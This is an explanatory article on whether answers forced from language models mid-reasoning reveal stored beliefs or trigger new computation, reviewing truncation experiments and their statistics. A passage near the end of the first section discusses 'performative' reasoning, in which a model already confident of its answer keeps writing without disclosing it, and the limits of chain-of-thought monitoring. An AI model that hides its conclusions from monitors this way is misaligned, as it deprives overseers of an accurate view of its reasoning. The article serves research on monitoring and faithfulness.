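# Do forced early answers reveal a language model's current belief or trigger new computation?

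## What a forced early answer is and what could produce it

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A forced early answer is the answer a model gives when a researcher cuts that reasoning short and makes it answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. Researchers have since used the procedure to trace how a model's conclusion develops, and many of them treat the forced answer as the model's belief at the moment of the cut.

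That treatment assumes what may be called the stored-estimate reading, in which the model already represented the answer before anyone asked for it and the forced answer reveals it. On the fresh-computation reading, the request triggers the inference that produces the answer, which may not have existed anywhere in the model before the cut. Whether a stored estimate would count as a belief in the philosophical sense is a separate question. The two readings are hard to tell apart because of what happens inside a model between a question and an answer.

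### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. Given the tokens so far, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One run through all the network's layers is called a forward pass.

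Within a pass, each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), a layer's attention part moves information from one token's stream into another's, and its feedforward part processes each token separately. After the last layer, an output step gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the vocabulary.

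Attention matters most here because it lets a later pass use the results of an earlier one. At each position, the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The current position takes a weighted average of the values at its own and earlier positions, and the weight on each value grows with the match between the current query and that position's key. Old keys and values do not change as the text grows, so software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

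Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so text that a researcher adds after a cut cannot alter the cache before it. Whatever the model had represented at the cut is the same whether a demand for the answer or more reasoning comes next. A single pass can also carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps, because the network has a fixed number of layers and each step that depends on the previous one needs a later layer. Writing loosens this limit, since each written token goes back in at the bottom layer and the next pass can build on it.

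Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, makes use of this. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models of around 2022 did poorly on simple mathematical word problems, and making them larger did not help much. Showing them examples with intermediate steps raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of such problems, from 16% to 47%. Later "reasoning models" learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, usually in a thinking block with special markers at its start and end.

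### One forced answer, step by step

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a typical version of the procedure. After the model finishes reasoning, the researchers divide the text into steps. They keep only the first few steps, called the prefix. They then append the marker that closes the thinking block and an answer cue, a few words or symbols that leave the model little to do except answer. Repeating this after every step gives a sequence of answers, A₀ to Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning.

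In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a mechanical cue to force early answers to four-option multiple-choice questions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with open weights. Wherever they cut off the reasoning, they closed the thinking block and began a structured data field named "answer", stopping just after the opening quotation mark so that the natural next token was a letter. They allowed the model one token. They also applied the softmax to the logits for A, B, C and D alone, which gave a distribution over the options at that point. This discards any probability the model gave to other tokens, so a confident-looking distribution could in principle rest on a small part of the total. Boppana and colleagues chose their wording because it produced an immediate letter most often, which should keep that problem small.

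The model always does some computation after the cue. Each cue token passes through all the layers and can attend to the whole cache. Boppana and colleagues themselves note that the forced answer can draw on activations from every layer of the earlier text, and that the model has a few forward passes to combine them. Even a model with the finished answer in its cache needs at least one pass to find it and turn it into a token. The dispute is therefore about which computation occurs after the cue, and it can't be settled by showing that the model computed something or that it had no room to write out more reasoning.

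### Three routes to 408

Suppose a researcher asks a model to compute 17 × 24. The model splits the second number and begins with "17 × 20 = 340". The researcher cuts the text there and adds "the final answer is". The model then writes 408, which is correct. It could have reached this answer in at least three ways.

The model could have retrieved a finished answer. Its layers may have already computed 408 before the cue, perhaps while processing the question, and represented it in a vector in the cache. The cue would then only cause attention to read that vector.

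The model could have completed a calculation already under way. The text already contains 340. The cache may also hold the 4 left over from splitting 24, or the product 17 × 4 = 68. After the cue, the layers would compute whatever is missing and add 340 and 68.

Or it could have solved the problem anew by multiplying the 17 and the 24 from the question without using the 340. Recall from training belongs in this category too. A model that saw "17 × 24 = 408" often enough in training may recall it the way it recalls the capital of France. The answer would then come from the network's weights, which are the same at every point in every conversation, so we couldn't infer from it what the model had worked out by the time of the cut.

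Only retrieval fits the stored-estimate reading. Completion and solving anew both fit the fresh-computation reading, although in completion the prefix has already brought the model partway to an answer.

All of these routes are plausible. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, with only the multiplication and an equals sign in the prompt. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, got 40% of them right. The same researchers found that Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of products up to that size right. If models this small can often multiply without written steps, a larger one that prints 408 after a cut may not have used its prefix to get the answer.

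The errors provide the telling evidence for completion. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) classifies the cases in which forcing fails to extract the right answer. In 30% of them, the model printed a recognisable intermediate result, such as a partial sum. In the present example, the model would print 340. Such a model had begun the right calculation, but the cue came before it had finished.

Retrieval requires the model to compute an answer before it has any immediate use for one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why early positions contain information that is useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that helps only later, because training also adjusts earlier passes to reduce errors on later tokens. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the next token happen to help with later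 ones too. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, without letting errors on later tokens adjust earlier passes, which rules out pre-caching. Prediction error rose only from 3.28 to 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier positions at all, so most of the benefit of using earlier positions came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching increased with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and a network learned it readily on an artificial task that required it. A later study of Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also points to breadcrumbs as the main source of look-ahead. Models can therefore store an answer in advance, but we shouldn't presume that they do. They are more likely to store partial results that they need for their next few words anyway.

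How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what a forced answer shows. Bolton and colleagues note that Llama 3 represents whole numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, whereas Qwen models use one token per digit. A Llama model can print 408 after a single pass, while a Qwen model needs three, and the digits it has already printed feed into the later ones. A researcher who records only the first token from a Qwen model sees just "4", which the model could produce from a rough estimate of the product. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. A single token also doesn't imply a single act of recall. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of neurons generate the different digit positions, even though a model such as Llama 3 8B has one token for "347".

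All three routes produce 408, so the printed answer doesn't show which one the model used. Altering the prefix helps a little. If the researcher changes the line to "17 × 20 = 350", completion should give 418, while solving anew should still give 408. Retrieval should also give 408 if the model stored its answer while processing the question, because the question comes before the altered line and its part of the cache stays the same. The test therefore can't distinguish retrieval from solving anew, which is the distinction that matters most for claims about belief.

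### What each reading predicts

The routes differ in what they imply about the model's internal state and about its behaviour when conditions change. The table gives each route's simplified predictions for the 17 × 24 example.

| What the researcher examines | Retrieval (stored estimate) | Completion (fresh computation) | Solving anew (fresh computation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability before the cue | 408 is readable from activations in the prefix or question | 340, and perhaps 4 or 68, are readable; 408 is not | Only 17 and 24 need be readable |
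| Wording and length of the cue | Little effect, so long as the cue asks for the answer | Some effect; extra cue tokens give more room to finish | Largest effect, above all on hard questions |
| Agreement with free continuation (letting the model reason on with no cue) | High, wrong answers included, unless later reasoning changes the estimate | Rises as fewer steps remain | Matches the model's success without any reasoning, wherever the cut falls |
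| Blocking access to the question after the cue | The answer survives | The answer survives only if the prefix or cache supplies the missing 4 or 68 | The answer fails |

In simple cases, failure to decode an answer from a model's activations can be evidence against a stored answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it solved two-step sums. The probes recovered the final answer at most 18% of the time before the written reasoning began, and up to 97% of the time during it. A successful probe is harder to interpret. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed that every input token that was varied in the experiments left a trace at the last position of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to find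 a computed result may therefore be working it out from copies of the inputs. A value can also be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it.

A forced answer can depend on the cue for different reasons. If an answer appears with a long cue but not with a short one, the model may have used the extra tokens for computation. Until the model writes a token of its own, those tokens give it more positions to compute at, but not a longer chain of dependent steps. A poorly designed cue can also keep the model from giving an answer it has already stored. In 59% of the failures in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, the model emitted at most two characters, which the paper attributes to an "answer now" reflex that bypasses the usual evaluation. Boppana and colleagues suspect that forced answers did relatively badly in their smaller models because an abrupt end to the thinking block is unlike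 the text the model would have produced by itself.

Agreement between a forced answer and the answer from free continuation is the weakest evidence when both are correct. A model that is good at arithmetic will get the correct product, 408, by any route, so the two answers would match even if the model reached them differently. Shared mistakes, especially unusual ones, are better evidence, though a habitual error in the weights could also produce them.

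Blocking access to the question is the closest thing to a direct test of the difference, and the clearest example of the method comes from research on a related problem. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model computes its confidence in an answer when someone requests it or retrieves a value that it cached earlier. In Gemma 3 27B, they stopped the position that produces the confidence rating from attending to the question and the answer. The rating's first token changed in about 10% of trials, no more than under a control intervention. When they blocked access to the line break directly after the answer, it changed in about 21%. They conclude that the model had cached its confidence there. However, stated confidence is not a forced answer, and a model that has just finished an answer has more to evaluate than one stopped at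 "340".

Their experiment also shows how such a test can mislead. With a longer prompt, blocking the same line break had no effect, probably because the information had spread through more than a hundred intervening tokens. The same could happen to the numbers in a question. If later tokens carry copies of 17 and 24, a model cut off from the question can still multiply them from scratch, and its correct answer will look like retrieval of a stored result. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may need the question only to identify which stored value the cue refers to.

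### Why the difference matters

Claims that models "decide early" rest heavily on forced answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gave a forecasting model an empty thinking block followed by an answer cue. On 67% of test questions, the forced forecast matched the model's usual one, and the paper describes the committed answer as "mostly pre-set". On those questions, the written reasoning led to the same forecast as an immediate reply. The model may have already made that forecast when it began to reason, or it may equally have produced it twice, once in response to the cue and once through the reasoning. Final answers don't always appear this early. In the experiments of *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the model's answer after the first step was right on fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right.

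The question also matters for safety monitoring, in which a person or a second model reads the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions or faulty logic. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without disclosing it, and they warn that a monitor that reads only the text may lag behind the model's internal state. On the stored-estimate reading, the text does leave out a conclusion the model has already reached, and a monitor would need access to the activations to find it. On the fresh-computation reading, an early forced answer shows only that the model could have managed without the rest of its reasoning. The written steps may still have produced the answer in the uninterrupted run, and reading them would still be informative. Even so, monitoring the text would have limits, because a model that can finish a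 task in a few forward passes does not need to write down how it did so.

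## Experiments that cut reasoning short and ask for the answer

Lanham and colleagues devised their truncation test in 2023 to find out whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer at all. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. Before the first sentence and after each one, the researchers asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded its probabilities for the options.

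For each cut, the researchers measured how often the forced answer matched the answer after the full chain. A same-answer curve plots this rate against the share of the chain that was kept. A curve that starts at 100% and stays there means the reasoning never changed the answer. To compare tasks, the researchers measured the area between the curve and the 100% line. A larger area means the answer depended more on the removed sentences.

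| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
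| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the bottom three tasks. On AQuA, forced answers seldom matched the final answer until the last two sentences. The area was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-largest area, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, so it often replaced one answer with another that was no more likely to be right.

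Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model writes it after its conclusion is settled. They argue that when further sentences no longer change the forced answer, the model has produced them "after the conclusion was already inevitable". They caution that post-hoc reasoning can still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and that they could not independently observe the model's internal process.

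### What an unchanged answer can mean

If a model gives the same answer at every cut, it may have settled on that answer early and kept it. It could also be solving the question again at each cut, which would produce the same pattern.

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Each set of answers missed only 4% of the questions, so both must be correct on at least 92%. Most of the agreement on this task therefore follows from the model's skill, and would appear whether or not it had stored anything. On ARC Challenge, accuracies of 88% and 90% give a minimum of 78% by the same calculation. The actual agreement was above 90%, so the model tended to succeed and fail on the same questions in both conditions, which we would expect under either reading.

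Results on model size are open to the same doubt. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight tasks. They also tested sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and found that answers given with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and shorter sums, which they took as a rise in post-hoc reasoning. On the fresh-computation reading, a larger model can do more arithmetic in the few passes it has after the cue, while on the stored-estimate reading it can finish the sum as it reads the question. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in a model's confidence as it reasoned and likewise found that reasoning seemed unnecessary more often on tasks that take fewer steps.

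Forced answers that change as more of the reasoning is included are more informative than ones that stay the same. They show that the output doesn't depend only on an answer the model settled on while reading the question. But a late change may be trivial, because the model in the 2023 experiments nearly always stated its answer in its last sentences and could copy it from there.

A second test in the same study suggests that truncation understates how much the reasoning influences the answer. The researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue reasoning from it. On all eight tasks, the answer changed more than under truncation: the area was 0.07 rather than 0.02 on ARC Easy, and 0.52 rather than 0.44 on AQuA. Some reasoning that appears post-hoc under truncation could therefore still change the answer when it contained a mistake. Replacing the reasoning with a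 string of dots did not raise accuracy.

The same-answer curve also depends on how the model writes out its reasoning. In a companion study, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had models split a question into subquestions and answer those first. Lanham and colleagues report that this made answers depend more on the written steps, by both the truncation and the mistake measures. We therefore shouldn't treat the curve as a fixed fact about when a model settles a given question.

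### Answer trajectories

Reasoning models write much longer chains than the four-sentence ones of 2023, so researchers can follow a forced answer through many more steps. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* supplies formal definitions for this. It calls the sequence of forced answers, A₀ to Aₙ, the answer trajectory, with one step per sentence. The position of the last switch is

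t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }, with i running from 0 to n − 1,

and t* = −1 if the answer never changes. Let s = t* + 1 be the first sentence after which the answer stays the same, and let Tᵢ be the number of reasoning tokens up to the end of sentence i. The model then writes Tₙ − Tₛ tokens after its last switch.

Trajectories often contain brief flips, in which the answer changes and returns to its earlier value within a few sentences. The researchers filter these out with a rule called hold-for-k, under which the smoothed answer Ãᵢ takes a new value only once that value has appeared k times in a row:

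Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ = … = Aᵢ₋ₖ₊₁; otherwise Ãᵢ = Ãᵢ₋₁.

Take an invented chain of ten sentences with 50 tokens each. Let k = 3, and let the smoothed sequence start from A₀.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | C | B | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | B | B | B | B | B | D | D | D | D | D | D |

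The raw answer changes five times. The last change falls between sentences 6 and 7, so t* = 6 and the model writes 500 − 350 = 150 tokens afterwards. Smoothing removes both appearances of C and leaves only the change from B to D, which registers at sentence 5, the third D in a row. Now t* = 4, and 500 − 250 = 250 tokens follow the change. D first appeared at sentence 3, with 350 tokens to go. One set of forced answers therefore gives three possible points at which the model settled on its answer.

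Smoothing the data affects the published results. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the headline finding is that forced answers changed in only 32% of queries, with an average of 760 tokens after the last change. In the raw trajectories, answers changed in 2% of queries when the model had to choose a software tool, 41% on multiple-choice questions, 47% when it wrote a search query and 81% when the answer was a number. The plain average of these is 43%. It falls to about 31% after smoothing and weighting by the number of questions, so the headline figure probably describes smoothed data. The 760 tokens also match the smoothed average, while the raw average is about 550.

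Differences between tasks matter more than either average. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at random points, their most aggressive setting saved 99% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on numeric ones. "Decide early" is a fair description of tool choice, where the answer almost never changed, but it fits mathematics badly.

Brief flips were common. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.0 per chain on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 on numeric ones, and the average across all models was about three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average was 6.6.

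If each forced answer reported a belief, the model would have to give up its view and return to it several times per question, often within a sentence or two. This is possible, since reasoning models do try out alternatives in writing. But flips can also have causes other than a change of belief. The researchers recorded whichever option or number had the highest probability, so a shift from 49% to 51% can count as a change of answer. A cut may also fall just after a sentence about option C, and the cue could then produce C because the text was just discussing it.

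*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* attributes the flips to local instability and sensitivity to nearby text, so it treats them as noise, but it doesn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, a single forced answer is an unreliable guide to the model's conclusion, even in trajectories without flips. Smoothing can't fix this, because it assumes that a real decision lasts at least k sentences. Smoothed trajectories will tend to show a model that makes few decisions and sticks to them, whether or not the model works that way.

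### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Forecasting questions have free-form answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium, so two answers are much less likely to agree by chance than on a four-option test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared immediate and reasoned forecasts from EF-32B, a model trained for forecasting, sampling each kind ten times per question. The two kinds of forecast matched 67% of the time on the main test set, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets from a different source. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the main set and by less on the other two. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions.

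These results are strong evidence that the written reasoning added little, but weaker evidence that the forecast was "pre-set", because the forced and reasoned forecasts both draw on the same prompt, which usually includes several news articles. When the forced forecast was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. These shared errors point to a common source, but that source could be a misleading article in the prompt.

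A researcher who records only the top forced forecast can also mistake one of several weak candidates for a belief. To measure how spread out the model's probability was, the researchers took the eight most probable answers after the cue, rescaled their probabilities pᵢ to sum to 1, and computed the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 2.08 when all eight are equally likely. The test questions covered this entire range. In the third of questions with the lowest H, the model's reasoned answers were right about 56% of the time, compared with 13% in the third with the highest. Reasoning mostly added probability to the candidate that already led.

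The same measure also has a practical use. Skipping the reasoning whenever the immediate answers looked concentrated enough cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This use only requires the immediate answers to be as good as those given after reasoning, whether or not they reveal the model's current belief.

### Which answer is available at a given point

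Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, make a narrower claim for the method. They tested whether instructions and settings that shorten reasoning help a model reach a good answer sooner or only make it stop sooner, by comparing runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. Their main models were Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They used the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

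They measured the model's answer in several ways. If a run had finished by the cut-off, they could use the model's own answer. If not, they closed the thinking block and took the most probable option letter. As a further check, they let the model write up to 16 tokens after the cut and looked for a letter there. They also varied the prompt around the reasoning. One version kept the instructions the model had been given when it wrote the reasoning, and another put all the reasoning under the same standard prompt, so that any difference in the answers had to come from the reasoning text.

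Technical checks supported the measurements. After 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B put 99.5% of its total probability on the option letters for GPQA Diamond and 96.5% for MMLU-Pro, so considering only those letters discarded little probability. Written answers were about as accurate as the most probable letters, at 58.7% and 58.5% on MMLU-Pro. When applied to finished reasoning, the forced readout reproduced the model's own answer in at least 98.3% of cases.

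This last check is weak evidence about unfinished reasoning, because a finished chain usually contains its answer and the model can just copy it. Carlon and colleagues ran a control with 96 artificial questions that contained no information about their answers. When scripted reasoning stated a "candidate answer" at the beginning, the forced answer after 64 tokens was right every time. When the statement came after those 64 tokens, accuracy at that point was 25%, which is chance. The control confirms that the readout picks up an answer written in the text, but it also shows that a forced answer can come from copying, without a hidden estimate or any problem-solving.

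The best-known results in this literature plot accuracy against reasoning length. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 50.4% with no reasoning to 76.6% with up to 8,192 tokens, almost matching the 76.8% of uninterrupted runs. However, the breakdown of these results suggests that the model's belief does not improve steadily as it reasons.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Runs still unfinished | Forced answers correct in unfinished runs | Correct answers over all runs |
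|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 76.6% |

The overall figure counts the model's own answer for every run that has finished. The accuracy of forced answers, which come only from unfinished runs, stayed between 50% and 52%. Most of the rise therefore comes from runs finishing. By 512 tokens, 97 of the 500 runs had finished, and the figures imply that about 92% of their answers were right.

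The questions in the flat column change from row to row, so the column doesn't prove that unfinished reasoning is useless. The model tends to finish reasoning sooner on easy questions, so the 403 questions still open at 512 tokens were probably harder than average. If so, the model would have scored below 50.4% on them with no reasoning, and its score of 52.4% may be a real gain. By 8,192 tokens, only 29 questions remain. Researchers would have to follow a fixed set of questions through every cut to measure how a forced answer develops.

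The prefix controls give better evidence that unfinished reasoning contributes to the answer. Carlon and colleagues kept the question and replaced the reasoning before the cut with text of the same length. They tried reasoning the model had written for a different question, the original tokens in shuffled order, and tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

| Text before the cut | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
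|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 52% | 39% |
| Shuffled tokens | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| Reasoning about another question | 34% | 21% |

Replacing the reasoning with another question's reasoning lowered scores by about 18 points in both models, so the forced answer depended on the particular reasoning that came before it. An answer stored while the model read the question would have stayed in the cache after the swap. For many questions, then, either the model had stored no such answer or the swapped-in reasoning overrode it.

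The 18 points probably overstate how much the original reasoning helped. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question did worse than random tokens, which suggests that it misled the models, perhaps by supporting an option letter that meant something else in the question being asked. The original reasoning did better than random tokens by 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for gpt-oss-20b. Random text may itself do harm, so these figures may also overstate the benefit.

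After a stretch of random tokens, with no written reasoning about the question, Qwen3-14B still answered correctly 39% of the time. Guessing would yield 25% on GPQA Diamond and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. Forcing an answer always produces some letter, and the model can often get the right one from the question alone.

Carlon and colleagues state that their readouts "measure which answer is available, not when the model decided". An answer is available at a given point if the model would produce it when someone stops the reasoning there and asks for one. A decision would be an event in the uninterrupted run, where no one asks for an early answer. An answer could be available from the first token because the model can always work it out on demand, even if the ordinary run doesn't arrive at it until the end.

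Their software feeds the saved reasoning back to the model under a standard prompt, whose instructions may differ from the original ones. The model then computes new keys and values for that text, which may not match the ones it held while writing. The answer therefore shows how the model responds to the text under the standard prompt, but it can't establish when something happened in a run under different instructions. The researchers also compared three wordings of the cue and found that the small gap between prompted and unprompted runs hardly changed. That supports their comparison of prompts, but it doesn't establish that individual answers stay the same when the cue changes.

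Token counts are also a poor guide to how much of its reasoning a model has completed. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Carlon and colleagues compared each finished low- or medium-effort run with a high-effort run on the same question, cut off at the same length. The finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. With gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, low effort scored 75.5% and the truncated high-effort runs scored 49.2%, although high effort can score better if it runs to the end. When the researchers cut all runs off at 512 tokens, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between effort levels in pairs where neither run had finished. Low accuracy on forced answers after a few hundred tokens may only mean that the model was partway through a longer chain of reasoning.

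Confidence also changed sharply when a run finished. When a finished low- or medium-effort run was wrong, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, task and setting. When a truncated high-effort run gave a wrong answer, this happened in 0.3% to 25% of cases. The model seems to become nearly certain largely because it has written a conclusion, and it does so just as readily when the conclusion is false.

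Runs that end in a wrong answer are the hardest to explain if the model decides early. Carlon and colleagues selected 123 such runs by Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond and cut them off after 512 tokens. The forced answer was correct in 30% of them and matched the eventual wrong answer in 41%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 26% and 43%. Agreement would be higher in a sample that included successful runs. Still, if the forced answer is a belief, the model held the right one in more than a quarter of these cases and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Alternatively, the cue prompted a quick answer that played no part in the longer reasoning.

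## Forced answers compared with reasoning allowed to continue

Researchers can judge whether a forced answer represents the reasoning it interrupts by comparing it with the answers the model reaches when allowed to continue. The simplest comparison uses the final answer of the same chain, but that answer comes from a single run, and the model might have reached a different one on another try. A fuller comparison samples many continuations from the same prefix, without a cue to answer early, and lets each one reach an answer. Forced answers from short prefixes are much worse than the answers these continuations reach, and researchers disagree about why.

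### Two distributions from one prefix

Take a question q and a prefix c. When a researcher adds an answer cue s, the model gives a probability to each answer a that it might print:

P_forced(a) = P(a | q, c, s).

Without the cue, the model first writes some further reasoning r, which differs from run to run. The free distribution averages over these continuations, weighting each by the probability that the model would write it:

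P_free(a) = Σᵣ P(r | q, c) · P(a | q, c, r).

There are far too many possible continuations to add up, so researchers sample a few, usually 8 or 16, and count the answers.

The total variation distance, d_TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers, and it equals half the sum of the differences for the individual answers. Suppose a model has got as far as "17 × 20 = 340" on the way to 17 × 24, with these invented probabilities:

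| Answer | Free | Forced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 340 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 398 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 1.10, so the distance is half that, 0.55. The set that produces this distance contains 408 and 398, which together have a probability of 0.95 in the free distribution and 0.40 in the forced one.

For the correct answer alone, the gap is 0.45. This gap can never exceed the total variation distance. If a* is the correct answer,

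P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ max over A of |P_free(A) − P_forced(A)| = d_TV,

because a* by itself is one of the sets A.

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* proves this bound and uses it to show that a measured gap of 0.45 means the cue shifted the model's answers by at least 0.45. But the inequality holds for any two distributions, so it can't explain the gap. The cue may have blocked an answer the model already had, or the free continuations may have given the model time to work out an answer it lacked. The paper also claims that the bound predicts larger gaps for stranger cues. An upper limit doesn't imply this, since a cue could move a lot of probability from one wrong answer to another and leave the gap at zero.

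### The size of the gap

The main experiment in *The Detection-Extraction Gap* used MATH-500, which contains 500 competition math problems. The researchers cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and sampled eight free continuations from each prefix. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, they called a problem recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were right. To force an answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, took the most probable token at each step, and stopped when the box closed or after 64 tokens.

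With 10% of the chain in place, about 70% of the 500 problems (roughly 350) were recoverable, but only 34% of the forced answers (roughly 170) were right. According to the abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable problems, but this figure appears to use the wrong denominator. The paper reports 208 problems that were recoverable but had a wrong forced answer, which is 42% of all 500 problems and 59% of the 350 recoverable ones. The 59% figure agrees with a statement in the body of the paper that forcing fails on the majority of recoverable problems. The counts also imply that nearly 30 of the correct forced answers came from problems that free continuation did not reliably solve.

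In two of the failures, all eight continuations reached the right answer but the forced answer was wrong. The first problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The forced answer was 50 until 80% of the chain was in place. The second problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. The forced answer was 4, which the paper labels f(1), but f(1) is 2. The model printed f(f(1)), the second of the four steps.

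Both wrong answers are at most two characters long. The paper's largest category of failure is outputs of that length, so it may include other intermediate values and sign errors. We therefore shouldn't use its size to measure how often the cue triggered a thoughtless reply.

Forced accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the cue. On 100 of the problems, the researchers tried five cues after the same prefixes. Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41%, so on at least 36 problems the model could give the right answer after one cue but not after another. The paper stresses that forced answers were less accurate than free continuations with every cue. Free continuations were right 80% of the time, 39 points above the best cue. But because the cue mattered so much, a wrong forced answer is weak evidence that the model couldn't have given a better answer at that point.

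The gap narrows as the chain gets longer. For Qwen3-32B, the paper reports a gap of 54 points at 10% of the chain, 29 at 30% and 9 at 50%, although another of its tables implies 41 points at the start. The most accurate of the five model configurations, gpt-oss-120b, had the largest early gap. From the 10% mark, its free continuations were correct 92% of the time, compared with 22% for its forced answers.

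### Recoverable answers and stored answers

The paper is subtitled "Models Know the Answer Before They Can Say It", and its evidence is that free continuations from a short prefix nearly always succeed. But the model could be working out the answer during the continuation, just as someone who has only copied out a long division problem will get it right almost every time without knowing the answer yet.

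The lengths of the continuations suggest that the models still had most of their reasoning left to do at the 10% mark. In a check on 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 2,276 tokens after that mark, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original chains. A forced answer had at most 64 tokens.

High early recoverability also follows almost automatically from high accuracy. Suppose a model solves 82% of a set of problems, and we cut its chains after 200 tokens and let it continue under the same settings. A prefix plus a new continuation is equivalent to an ordinary run, so on average 82% of the continuations must be right, whatever the first 200 tokens contain. This rule is exact for cuts at a fixed number of tokens but only approximate for cuts at a fixed percentage of the chain, because the cut's position then depends on the chain's full length. Qwen3-32B solved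 82% of MATH-500 in single complete runs. For continuations from the 10% mark, the paper reports an average of 75% in one place and 82% in another, so the prefix seems to have contributed little.

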